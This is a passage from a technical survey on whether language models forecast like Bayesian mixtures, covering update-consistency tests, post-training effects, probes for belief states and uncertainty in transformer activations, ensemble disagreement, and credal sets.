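Drift is still a defect for some uses. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results from 50 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the other 50. The order of the patients carries no information, so the forecast for a patient shouldn't depend on how many imaginary patients the model has already generated. The results show that these models are unreliable for such a task, whatever hypotheses might explain their forecasts.

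Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five separately sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones also removed most of it, and this method worked on OLMo 3 7B too.

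As Kim and colleagues note, a settled average is necessary for the martingale property but does not establish it. A settled forecast can also be wrong. Without the sampled answers in the prompt, Llama's settled forecasts picked the right option on 50 percent of the commonsense questions, compared with 78 percent when it answered each question once. A list of repeated answers is an unusual document, and the model may have been predicting how such lists look as well as the right answer.

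### Updates that are too small

Another approach checks whether new evidence changes a model's forecasts by the right amount. Suppose a story leaves open whether a speaker comes from Norway or Brazil, and the speaker then mentions shovelling snow. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of Norway over Brazil should rise by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the remark from a Norwegian divided by its probability from a Brazilian. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) takes all of these probabilities from the language model itself. Its *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the actual and the required changes over 6,460 similar cases.

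The models had only been through pretraining, so this is one of the more direct tests of the mixture claim. The table gives results for the smallest and largest listed models from three of the five families. The slope compares the size of the actual changes with the size of the required changes, and would be 1 for an exact Bayesian.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
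| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Across all the models, the coefficient correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at 0.906. Larger models thus updated more consistently, at least up to about 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

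But a correlation ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as Bayes' rule requires would still score 1. After one head from the drawer, a predictor with a slope of 0.46 would raise the weight on the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.65 instead of 0.8, and would forecast heads with probability 0.59 instead of 0.68. Imran and colleagues think this may also explain why a 2023 study by Lukas Fluri and co-authors, which measured the size of errors, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

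A perfect predictor of text might not have a slope of 1. The likelihood comes from a text in which the speaker's country precedes the remark, while the posterior comes from one in which the remark comes first. Bayes' rule relates probabilities within a single joint distribution, but people might write these two texts in different circumstances. The test therefore measures whether a model treats them as two descriptions of the same facts. Imran and colleagues caution that the probability of a string of tokens is only a proxy for credence in the claim it expresses.

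### Learning a user's preferences

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes how Google researchers tested updating during a conversation. In each round, a language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has fixed preferences about these features, and the model has five rounds to work them out.

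A program that applied Bayes' rule to the possible preferences chose correctly 81 percent of the time in the final round. The language models did considerably worse, and their accuracy often stopped improving after the first round. Human participants improved more than most of the models but also did worse than the program. A common failing was relying on a fixed heuristic, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

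The researchers then fine-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families in two ways. In *oracle teaching*, the models imitated an assistant that already knew the user's preferences and always chose correctly. In *Bayesian teaching*, they imitated the Bayesian program, including its mistaken early guesses. Both improved the models, but Bayesian teaching worked better every time. The models it produced agreed with the program about 80 percent of the time. They also got better at recommending hotels and products from an online shop, which were not part of this training.

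Imitating the Bayesian program's guesses works better than imitating the correct answers, even though some of those guesses are wrong. With unlimited data and log loss, the optimality theorem implies that correct answers should be enough, because the best forecast of the user's choice is the posterior predictive. But Bayesian teaching may reach the same kind of forecast from fewer examples, because the program's guess depends only on evidence the model can also see, while an early correct answer depends partly on preferences the conversation has not yet revealed, which are noise to the model.

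These models fell short before fine-tuning even though they had learned from huge amounts of text. One reason may be that people rarely write out long exchanges in which one person updates correctly about the other's flight preferences. A model could therefore predict text well without much training on this kind of inference.

### Forming a mixture and stating it

A model can also fail a test by stating the wrong probability even when its forecasts contain the right information. The optimality theorem is about predicting the next token of a document. If a user asks for the probability that a coin is the 0.8 coin, a perfect predictor of text assigns a probability to each answer that might follow. After one head, it might give a 70 percent chance to the answer "80 percent", because a competent writer would say so, and a 30 percent chance to "50 percent", because many writers would ignore the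 toss. These forecasts would be an exact mixture over writers, but the model would state a wrong posterior in three conversations out of ten.

Estimates decoded from a model's internal activations offer a partial check on whether it predicts as a Bayesian mixture. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports that, in games with hidden information, these estimates were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five comparisons. In early rounds, they also followed Bayes' rule more closely than the stated answers did. Their agreement with Bayes' rule weakened as the games continued, falling below half its initial level by the tenth round in the simplest games.

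In October 2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal) tested the posteriors that newer models state. The models were given eight fictional classes of protein, a prior, and the exact probabilities of every experimental result, and had to state the posterior after each of up to six experiments. When five open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, had to answer without reasoning first, their final probability for the true class was more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

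With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program's performance. A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. Models without tools identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote and ran a suitable simulation and again matched the program's performance.

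These successes show that language models can carry out Bayesian calculations, but they are not evidence that each next-token forecast is a Bayesian mixture. A model could apply Bayes' rule step by step in its written reasoning even if its direct forecasts were poor. The failures when models answer without written reasoning are equally hard to interpret, because stating eight accurate probabilities at once requires difficult arithmetic as well as the right evidence.

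Filbry and colleagues also asked models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed the basic rules of probability. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes 60 and 50 percent, for example, a bettor can profit by selling it both bets at those prices. When the questions came in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained such contradictions for almost every model and rule. When the same questions came in one chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Within a chat, a model can see its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them, so this agreement doesn't show that the answers came from one stable distribution.

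Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the averaging formula itself. In one type of problem, the prompt describes a news source that may be careful or careless, giving its track record and its report on a claim. Separate questions ask for the probability that the claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careful and if it is careless. Averaging the last two answers, weighted by the probability of each kind of source, should give the direct answer to the first question. The table, from October 2026, shows the average gap between this weighted average and the direct answer, and the direct answer's average error compared with the exact solution. Both are in natural log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 percent.

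| Model | Gap from its own average | Error against the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The best models therefore average almost correctly over the weights and conditional probabilities they output. Their errors are larger than their gaps, because a model can average correctly over inaccurate numbers. For every model, though, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors.

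The models had difficulty mostly in forming the probabilities. On synthetic problems that gave every probability, no model had an average gap above 0.055. On problems that gave the evidence only in words and combined several linked claims, the gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash also reworded some of the questions to see which gaps persisted. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero, so averaging repeated answers would remove much of the inconsistency, but Gemini's gaps persisted. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. All seven models reasoned before answering, so these results, like those of Filbry and colleagues, are about stated judgments.

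### Reinforcement learning changes the target

The chatbots in these tests have also been through post-training, and the optimality theorem covers only part of it. Supervised fine-tuning on written answers still minimizes log loss, so its ideal result is a posterior predictive for the fine-tuning examples instead of the original text. The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning from feedback, in which the model writes its own answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and training raises the expected score. This training has no outside sequence of tokens to predict, and the score is generally not a proper scoring rule applied to the model's probabilities.

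Suppose the model sees a coin from the drawer land heads once and must name the next toss, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probability of heads is 0.68, so the average reward is 0.68 for answering "heads" and 0.32 for "tails". The best policy is therefore to answer "heads" every time. If the model learned this policy, its token probabilities, read as a forecast, would suggest that heads was certain.

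In practice developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new model's distribution over answers to the reference model's. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the known optimum,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}},$$

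where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward. If the reference model gives heads 0.68 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimum gives heads 0.987. As a forecast of the toss, that has an expected log loss of 2.03 bits, compared with 0.90 for the original.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, and in his September 2026 paper Fan calls the result a Gibbs posterior. The reference model serves as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. But unlike a likelihood, a reward is whatever the developers choose to encourage. If graders prefer confident answers, those answers gain weight even when the evidence is weak. The result is also a distribution over answers, not over hypotheses about the world.

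Fan treats in-context learning and supervised fine-tuning in the same framework. For in-context learning, he relies on a theorem by Tomoya Wakayama and Taiji Suzuki, under conditions close to those of the optimality theorem, and assumes that the order of the examples carries no information. For reinforcement learning, he also assumes that the reference model gives some probability to every answer the new model might produce. His equivalences concern the ideal targets and the general form of the training updates, and he says practical algorithms may not reach those targets. His experiments on Qwen3 models compare training methods, so they don't test whether a model's forecasts match a Bayesian mixture.

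If training did reach the optimum, anyone who knew the rewards and $\beta$ could still recover the original forecast. Dividing each answer's probability by its exponentiated reward and rescaling would turn 0.987 back into 0.68. A different reward could preserve the forecast in another form. If the model had to write down a probability and was graded with the Brier score, the best number to write would be 0.68. The written number would then be the Bayesian forecast, and the model would put nearly all its token probability on that number.

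Most evidence about how post-training affects the mixture in practice is indirect. Fan discusses a report from DeepSeek that adding examples to the prompt often fails to help its R1 reasoning model and can worsen its performance. For an ideal mixture, additional relevant examples cannot raise the expected log loss. Fan attributes R1's behavior to reinforcement learning, which mainly used prompts without examples and so did not train the model to use them well.

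In the coin experiments, the predictions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfied the martingale property less closely than those of the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the cause, but the models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. Sobotka and colleagues compared their chat models with versions without instruction tuning and found qualitatively similar patterns, which suggests that the weaknesses they observed do not come from post-training alone.

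## Do the separate hypotheses survive inside the network?

A network that forecasts heads with probability 0.68 may or may not contain anything that corresponds to the two coins. Researchers can look for it in the residual stream, the vectors that a transformer builds up as it reads a sequence. Their expectations should depend on how much information about the past a good predictor has to keep.

### What a good predictor has to keep

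Pearl's defective machine makes mostly two-headed and two-tailed coins. The forecast for heads is 0.5 both before the first toss and after one head and one tail. If the next toss is heads, the forecast should rise to 0.99 in the first case but stay at 0.5 in the second. A network that kept only its current forecast couldn't do this, because it would have to update the same way in both cases.

A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the past that is as good as the whole past for forecasting. For the machine's coins, the counts of heads and tails are enough, so the network doesn't need a list of weighted hypotheses. For the drawer's two coins, the difference between the counts is enough. The difference and the weights determine each other, so a network that stores either one holds the same information.

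Log loss also doesn't reward a network for separating hypotheses that make the same predictions about every future observation. The network could treat the silver and copper coins of the earlier example as one coin forever without increasing its loss, because they have the same bias.

A recurrent network can't reread earlier tokens, so its memory has to hold everything about them that helps predict later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, cite a theorem to this effect from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction. They call its implication for transformers "much less obvious". A transformer can reread the sequence instead of storing a summary of it, but Shai and colleagues expected trained transformers to hold the full summary anyway, spread over the layers at each position.

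### Belief states

The coin from the drawer stays the same throughout a sequence, but many processes have a hidden state that changes as they run. The posterior over those hidden states, given the sequence so far, is the *belief state*. Write it as a row of probabilities $\eta$. For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After $x$ appears, the new belief state is

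$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator multiplies each state's weight by the probability of the token and the move. The denominator adds up the results, which gives the probability of the token. For the drawer, the matrix for heads has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the coin never changes. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), a head gives (0.4, 0.1), and dividing by 0.5 gives the familiar weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

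Different belief states can imply the same next forecast. One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. A predictor starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle. If it reads 0 and then 1, the next token must be the random bit. If it reads 1 and then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token has a 50 percent chance of being 0, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25 percent chance of being 0 in the second.

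### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues first trained a four-layer transformer, with vectors of 64 numbers, on a process with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. The process stays in the same state nine times out of ten, and each state has a different most likely token, which it emits about 77 percent of the time. If a predictor starts with equal weights on the three states, reading an A gives it a belief state of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the belief state becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Reading B and then A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05) instead, because more recent tokens are better evidence of the current state.

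Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and a long sequence applies these maps repeatedly. The belief states a predictor can reach therefore form a fractal, with copies of the pattern inside copies.

To look for this pattern in the network, the researchers used a *probe*, a simple model fitted to a network's activations. For every input sequence and position they recorded the activation vector $a$ in the last layer and calculated the correct belief state $b$. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ for which

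$$b \approx W a + c$$

held most closely. When they plotted the probe's estimates in the triangle, the fractal appeared.

A flexible enough fit can find patterns that aren't there, so several controls tested for this. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell along with the network's loss. A probe fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the other 80 percent. In another control, the belief states were shuffled among the inputs, so the targets still formed a fractal but no longer matched the sequences. A probe fitted to these targets placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

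The network would have needed this information to make its forecasts anyway. With these transition probabilities, the correct forecast for A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the weight on A's state, and the same holds for B and C. The three forecasts therefore determine the belief state. The experiment shows that the network arranges its activations in the geometry of the belief states, but it does not show that the network keeps any information that is missing from its forecasts.

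### Distinctions that never reach the output

Shai and colleagues' other main experiment used a process in which different belief states can give the same forecast for the next bit. The *Random–Random–XOR* process emits two random bits, followed by a 0 if they match or a 1 if they differ, and then starts again. It has five hidden states, and a predictor can be in any of 36 belief states. Once the earlier bits have revealed the position in the cycle, the forecast is 0.5 at the start of a triple and still 0.5 after the first bit, whether that bit was 0 or 1. But the next two bits will be equal after a 0 and different after a 1.

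The researchers measured the distance between the network's representations of every pair of belief states. They compared these distances with the distances between the true belief states and with those between the next-token forecasts. The R², which measures how well one set of distances accounts for another, was 0.95 for belief states and 0.31 for forecasts. For the three-state process, however, both sets matched the network's distances well.

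A linear probe could not recover the belief states from any single layer, including the last, but it succeeded when the researchers concatenated the vectors from all the layers. This fits the structure of a transformer, in which the unembedding uses the last layer's vector only to produce the next forecast, while attention at later positions can read what earlier layers have stored. Someone with access to the earlier layers could tell apart the three points where the correct forecast is 0.5, even though the output distributions there are identical. This is direct evidence that a network can keep a distinction inside while dropping it from its output.

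Comparing 0.95 with 0.31 somewhat overstates the contrast, because the researchers fitted the probe to belief states, not forecasts. Joining the layers also gave the probe several times as many inputs. But the probe's error fell as the network trained on this process too, which the probe's size can't explain.

Training need not have produced a linear representation of the belief states. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand in 2024, which solves the Random–Random–XOR task perfectly without one. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

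In both experiments the hidden state keeps changing, whereas a coin from the drawer is a fixed hypothesis. Shai and colleagues expect networks to also represent belief states about fixed hypotheses, but left that case for future work. The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

In this picture, the activations preserve the weight on each hidden state. The network's fixed parameters encode what each state predicts and turn the weights into a forecast, so the network doesn't have to compute a separate forecast for each hypothesis and then average them.

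### Separate beliefs about separate things

Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief state for a board game or ordinary prose would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network could hold it only in compressed form, for example by keeping separate beliefs about separate things. If five cities can each have three kinds of weather, there are 243 combinations, and it takes 242 numbers to give the probability of each one. If the cities' weather is independent, two numbers per city are enough, or ten in total.

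In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built a task with the same dimensions. Five small processes run in parallel, and each token is one of 432 arbitrary symbols that stand for combinations of their outputs, so nothing in the data marks the five parts. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the residual stream. After training, 11 did, whereas the full joint belief state would have needed 135. The beliefs about different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Networks with vectors of 480 numbers, which had room for all 242 dimensions of the joint belief state, also tended toward the factored form.

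Keeping beliefs separate can lose information. Suppose we know that two coins from drawers like the earlier one are the same type, but we don't know which type. In a full belief state, there is a 0.5 probability that both are 0.8 coins and a 0.5 probability that both are 0.2 coins, so the probability of two heads is 0.34. With separate beliefs, we keep only the fact that each coin is equally likely to be either type, so the probability of two heads is 0.25.

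Shai and colleagues (2026) created such dependencies by replacing some tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries evidence about all five processes, a random token carries none, and the predictor can't tell which it has seen. At every noise level, the networks' representations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded and recovered some of the lost information when there was a lot of noise, but when there was only a little, the networks kept the separate beliefs throughout training, even though a joint belief state would have predicted better. A network may therefore preserve its uncertainty about each part but lose information about how the parts depend on each other.

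In these experiments, each process's belief state corresponds one to one with the forecast for its own output. The experiments therefore show how a network arranges its uncertainty, but they don't show whether it holds more information than can be recovered from its output, so they don't repeat the Random–Random–XOR result.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (November 2026) extended the idea to processes that react to each other. Their "agents" are small automata with hidden memories, and each takes the other's last action as input. They proved that an observer who sees every action, and starts with independent beliefs about the agents' memories, can keep those beliefs separate without losing anything. Linear probes recovered the belief state for each agent from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992. With five agents passing messages around a circle,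 joint beliefs would have needed 124 dimensions to cover 95 percent of the variation. The network needed roughly a tenth as many, which is about the number that separate beliefs need.

The separation depends on what the observer can see. If one agent's actions are hidden, the observer has to infer them from the other's behaviour, which makes the two beliefs depend on each other. In one such process, hiding the actions raised the dimension of the exact belief state from 8 to about 22. The networks' dimensions rose from 16 to 27 on average, and rose in all ten comparisons.

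### Probes for types of uncertainty in language models

Nobody can write down the correct belief state for ordinary text, so researchers who study language models have to look for something else in the activations. A model may spread its probability over several continuations because it lacks knowledge, as when it is uncertain after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has only one correct continuation, or because many continuations are good, as after "Vänern is". Even a perfect predictor would spread its probability in the second case. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two cases can be told apart from a model's activations.

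They used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They collected tokens for which a small model's forecasts had entropy in a narrow range, such as 2 to 3 bits, so the forecasts looked about equally uncertain. The large model was nearly certain about some of these tokens and as unsure as the small model about others. The researchers then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two groups using only the small model's activations. To remove easy clues, they balanced the groups, including by the word just before the forecast.

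The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random token from the group where the large model is confident above a random token from the other group. Random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers trained every probe on Wikipedia articles. The last column shows how well the small model's entropy alone does on those articles.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Question sites | Entropy alone |
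|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 65 billion | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The probes also worked on other kinds of text, which makes it less likely that they had merely learned which topics in Wikipedia have definite answers. But the task was artificially easy, because the researchers left out tokens for which the large model was moderately confident. When those tokens were included, accuracy for the pair of models with 7 and 65 billion parameters fell from the high 80s to about 75 percent. The labels are also imperfect, because a fact that neither model has learned looks the same as real randomness.

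Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method without probes. They gave the model a prompt completed with one of its own candidate answers, then a marker for the start of a new document, then the same prompt again. If the model lacks a fact, a document stating that fact is useful evidence, and the forecast should move towards the candidate. If many continuations are possible, the one chosen in the first document is weak evidence about the next. The method resembles that of Johnson and colleagues, who trained models on pairs of independent answers, but it needs no training. For the pair of LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, it had an AUC of 0.68, against 0.56 for entropy. It failed on Pythia. In a test with LLaMA, it did little better than guessing when the document marker was left out.

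These results show that something in the activations tracks whether a question has a definite answer, but not that the model stores the rival answers as weighted hypotheses. The model could have learned that "the largest lake in" usually precedes one fixed name, and that it seldom predicts such names well, without representing what would follow if each candidate were true.

Most later probes have a different target. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts them by training target, and the largest group in its survey predicts whether an answer is correct. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) likewise defines probe-based methods as predicting whether a response is correct or factual. Such a probe doesn't need to separate ignorance from randomness, since either can make an answer wrong.

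Another popular target is *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Kossen and co-authors showed in 2024 that a linear probe can estimate this from one pass through the model. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) also recovers a label based on semantic entropy, with better results in later layers. Semantic entropy is a property of the model's outputs, though, so these probes measure with less computation what sampling can already measure.

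A probe also needs training examples on which the model is sometimes unsure. When only easy questions are available, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) alters a model to make it unsure about them, trains a probe on the altered model, and applies the probe to the original model on hard questions. The paper acknowledges that the activations used in training therefore differ from those used in testing.

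### Disagreement between networks shrinks

Training several networks and comparing their forecasts is an older way to look for disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows how averaging can hide it. Suppose half of all trained networks would give some label a probability of 0.8 and half would give it 0.2. Two networks picked at random disagree half the time. But if we average the forecasts within groups of 100 networks, nearly all the averages lie between 0.44 and 0.56, even though the networks within each group vary as much as before. Kirsch proves that disagreement between these averages falls to zero as the groups grow, and calls this "epistemic uncertainty collapse".

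Kirsch suspects that a single wide network behaves like one of these groups, because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks got wider, although their accuracy stayed about the same. He then took one of the widest networks and looked for ten subsets of its weights that could each classify the training images. These ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

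The search rewarded the subsets for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement instead of uncovering it. Kirsch says the result fits his explanation without proving it. His experiments on large image classifiers are easier to interpret. Those networks compute scores for each region of a picture and average them just before the output, so removing the average exposes separate predictions, up to 49 in the ResNet models. These predictions do differ, but they come from different parts of the picture, not from different hypotheses about it. Using their disagreement to judge which answers to trust gave mixed results.

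Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this trend in language models. Their main measure of disagreement is how much pooling the models' forecasts reduces log loss compared with the average single model. In the public model families they studied, making the models ten times larger cut disagreement by 24 to 37 percent. The rest of the avoidable loss, which includes mistakes that all the models share, fell by 42 to 53 percent. So disagreement shrinks in language models too, but it makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the entropy of text, which can only be estimated.

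At larger sizes, disagreement between models was also a better predictor than a probe like Ahdritz and colleagues' of where the models fell short of a stronger reference model. The models have to be trained separately for this to work well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that copies lose about 63 percent of their disagreement if they share the first half of their training, and about 82 percent if they share the first 90 percent.

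Differences between trained networks reflect uncertainty about their weights, not about the sequence being predicted. As networks approach the same ideal forecast, they should disagree less, whatever they store internally. A drop in disagreement between networks therefore doesn't show that the hypotheses disappear inside each one.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe can find information that plays no part in a forecast. A transformer receives the position of every token, so a probe could easily read off how many times someone has tossed the coin from the drawer. But the correct forecast depends only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. Ehrlich and colleagues cite several studies that found similar problems, including cases where researchers could decode an internal model of a task but the model turned out to be incoherent.

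Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with their interacting agents by changing the quantity inside the network and checking whether the forecast changed as the theory predicts. They replaced the part of the residual stream that represents the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, then compared the network's new forecast with the one that Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. The edit closed about 98 percent of the gap between the original forecast and the Bayesian one. Partial edits gave intermediate forecasts, which suggests that the network had learned a general relationship between beliefs and forecasts instead of memorizing cases. The same kind of edit did not steer forecasts effectively for some of the other processes they tried.

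This test covers only the next forecast. If the network also uses the belief state to update, an inserted belief should keep affecting forecasts as more tokens arrive. Shai and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they did not test whether their network used its belief states this way.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested whether one internal quantity controls several forecasts at once. In their task, a cause is plus or minus with equal probability, and each of two effects has the same sign as the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The network reads the cause and the two effects in random order, so it often has to forecast the cause from its effects.

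If the probability is 0.8, the arithmetic is the same as for the drawer. The cause corresponds to the choice of coin, and the effects to the tosses.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each and traced the calculation. After the attention step, one direction in the residual stream encodes which way the evidence points. Attention averages what it reads, so the value along this direction is about the same for two plus effects as for one, and near zero when the effects differ. The final normalization, which rescales the vector before the output, adds the strength of the evidence. The vector is shorter after two effects than after one, so the rescaling enlarges the value along this direction more.

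The exact posterior takes five values in each context, but a probe placed just after attention would detect only three. From that result, a reader might conclude that the network had lost information about the amount of evidence, but a later step restores it. The attention weights depend only on position, so they can't be posterior probabilities, even though the forecasts are close to Bayesian.

The researchers intervened by pushing the residual stream along the direction that carries the evidence. By Bayes' rule, if the probability that the cause is plus rises from 0.8 to 0.94, the forecast for the other effect should rise from 0.68 to 0.76. The forecasts for the cause and the other effect moved together nearly as the rule requires, and the match was closest in the context where the effects follow the cause 90 percent of the time. So one internal quantity acted as the weight on a hypothesis,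 and the averaged forecast followed from it.

In one context, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. The network still treated two matching effects as stronger evidence than one, but not twice as strong in log-odds, which would have been correct. It had therefore carried over from the other contexts part of its method for combining evidence. But the cause has its own token, so in most cases the network had to output the cause's probability. Mohammadpour and Franke suggest studying causes that never appear as tokens, which would show whether a network also holds a probability that it never has to output.

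Interventions of this kind need a known belief to insert. Ehrlich and colleagues say the pivotal next step is to find beliefs in networks where the correct ones are unknown. The probes of Ahdritz and colleagues only read a language model's activations. Their copying test suggests that LLaMA's forecasts respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the quantity the probes detect causes this difference. A researcher could test that by shifting the activations in the direction the probe uses and checking whether the model becomes more likely to adopt an answer from another document.

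## Does keeping weighted hypotheses make beliefs imprecise or choices cautious?

Some small transformers hold an internal quantity that works as the weight on a hypothesis. An agent built on such a network can have precise beliefs without settling on a hypothesis, and it can act without extra caution even though its leading hypothesis could be wrong. A posterior gives every event exactly one probability, however widely its weight is spread, and an agent that maximizes expected payoff needs only that probability for a single choice. Its beliefs become imprecise only if it leaves some hypotheses unweighted. To be more cautious when hypotheses disagree, it would need a different rule for choosing.

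### Weighted posteriors and credal sets

A forecaster who gives the two coins in the drawer equal weight forecasts heads with probability 0.5. A second forecaster knows both biases but declines to weight them, because nobody has explained how the coin was picked. A *credal set*, which is a set of probability functions with no weights on its members, models this second forecaster better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. For the drawer, the committee could have one member for every possible weight on the 0.8 coin. The members' forecasts for heads would cover every value from 0.2 to 0.8, and the committee would have no single forecast.

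The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. The table compares a single posterior with two committees.

| Prior weights on the 0.8 coin | Forecast before any toss | After 1 head | After 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| every value from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.38 to 0.78 | 0.79 to 0.80 |
| every value from 0 to 1 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 |

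The last row's committee gives the same range of forecasts however many heads come up, because some of its members start out certain, or almost certain, that the coin is the 0.2 coin. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. The middle row's committee leaves out the extreme weights and learns almost as fast as the single posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that inertia didn't trouble the statistician Peter Walley, who considered it a natural result of claiming complete ignorance and noted that sets just short of complete ignorance can give reasonable results.

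The two kinds of belief also lead to different choices when someone adds a small bonus to one option. A forecaster with a precise probability of 0.5 is indifferent between a dollar bet on heads and a dollar bet on tails, so an extra cent on heads makes the forecaster prefer heads. In the middle committee, some members favour heads and others favour tails, in both cases by far more than a cent. The extra cent doesn't change most members' preferences, so the committee still has no preference. A forecaster who has a posterior over hypotheses and maximizes expected payoff never shows this pattern.

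### Can a hierarchical model replace the set?

Much of the appeal of credal sets comes from cases where two forecasts are equal but the evidence behind them differs. A forecaster may have seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and know nothing about another. A forecast of 0.5 for both coins hides this difference. The philosopher James Joyce proposes representing the belief about the first coin by 0.5 and the belief about the second by the interval from 0 to 1.

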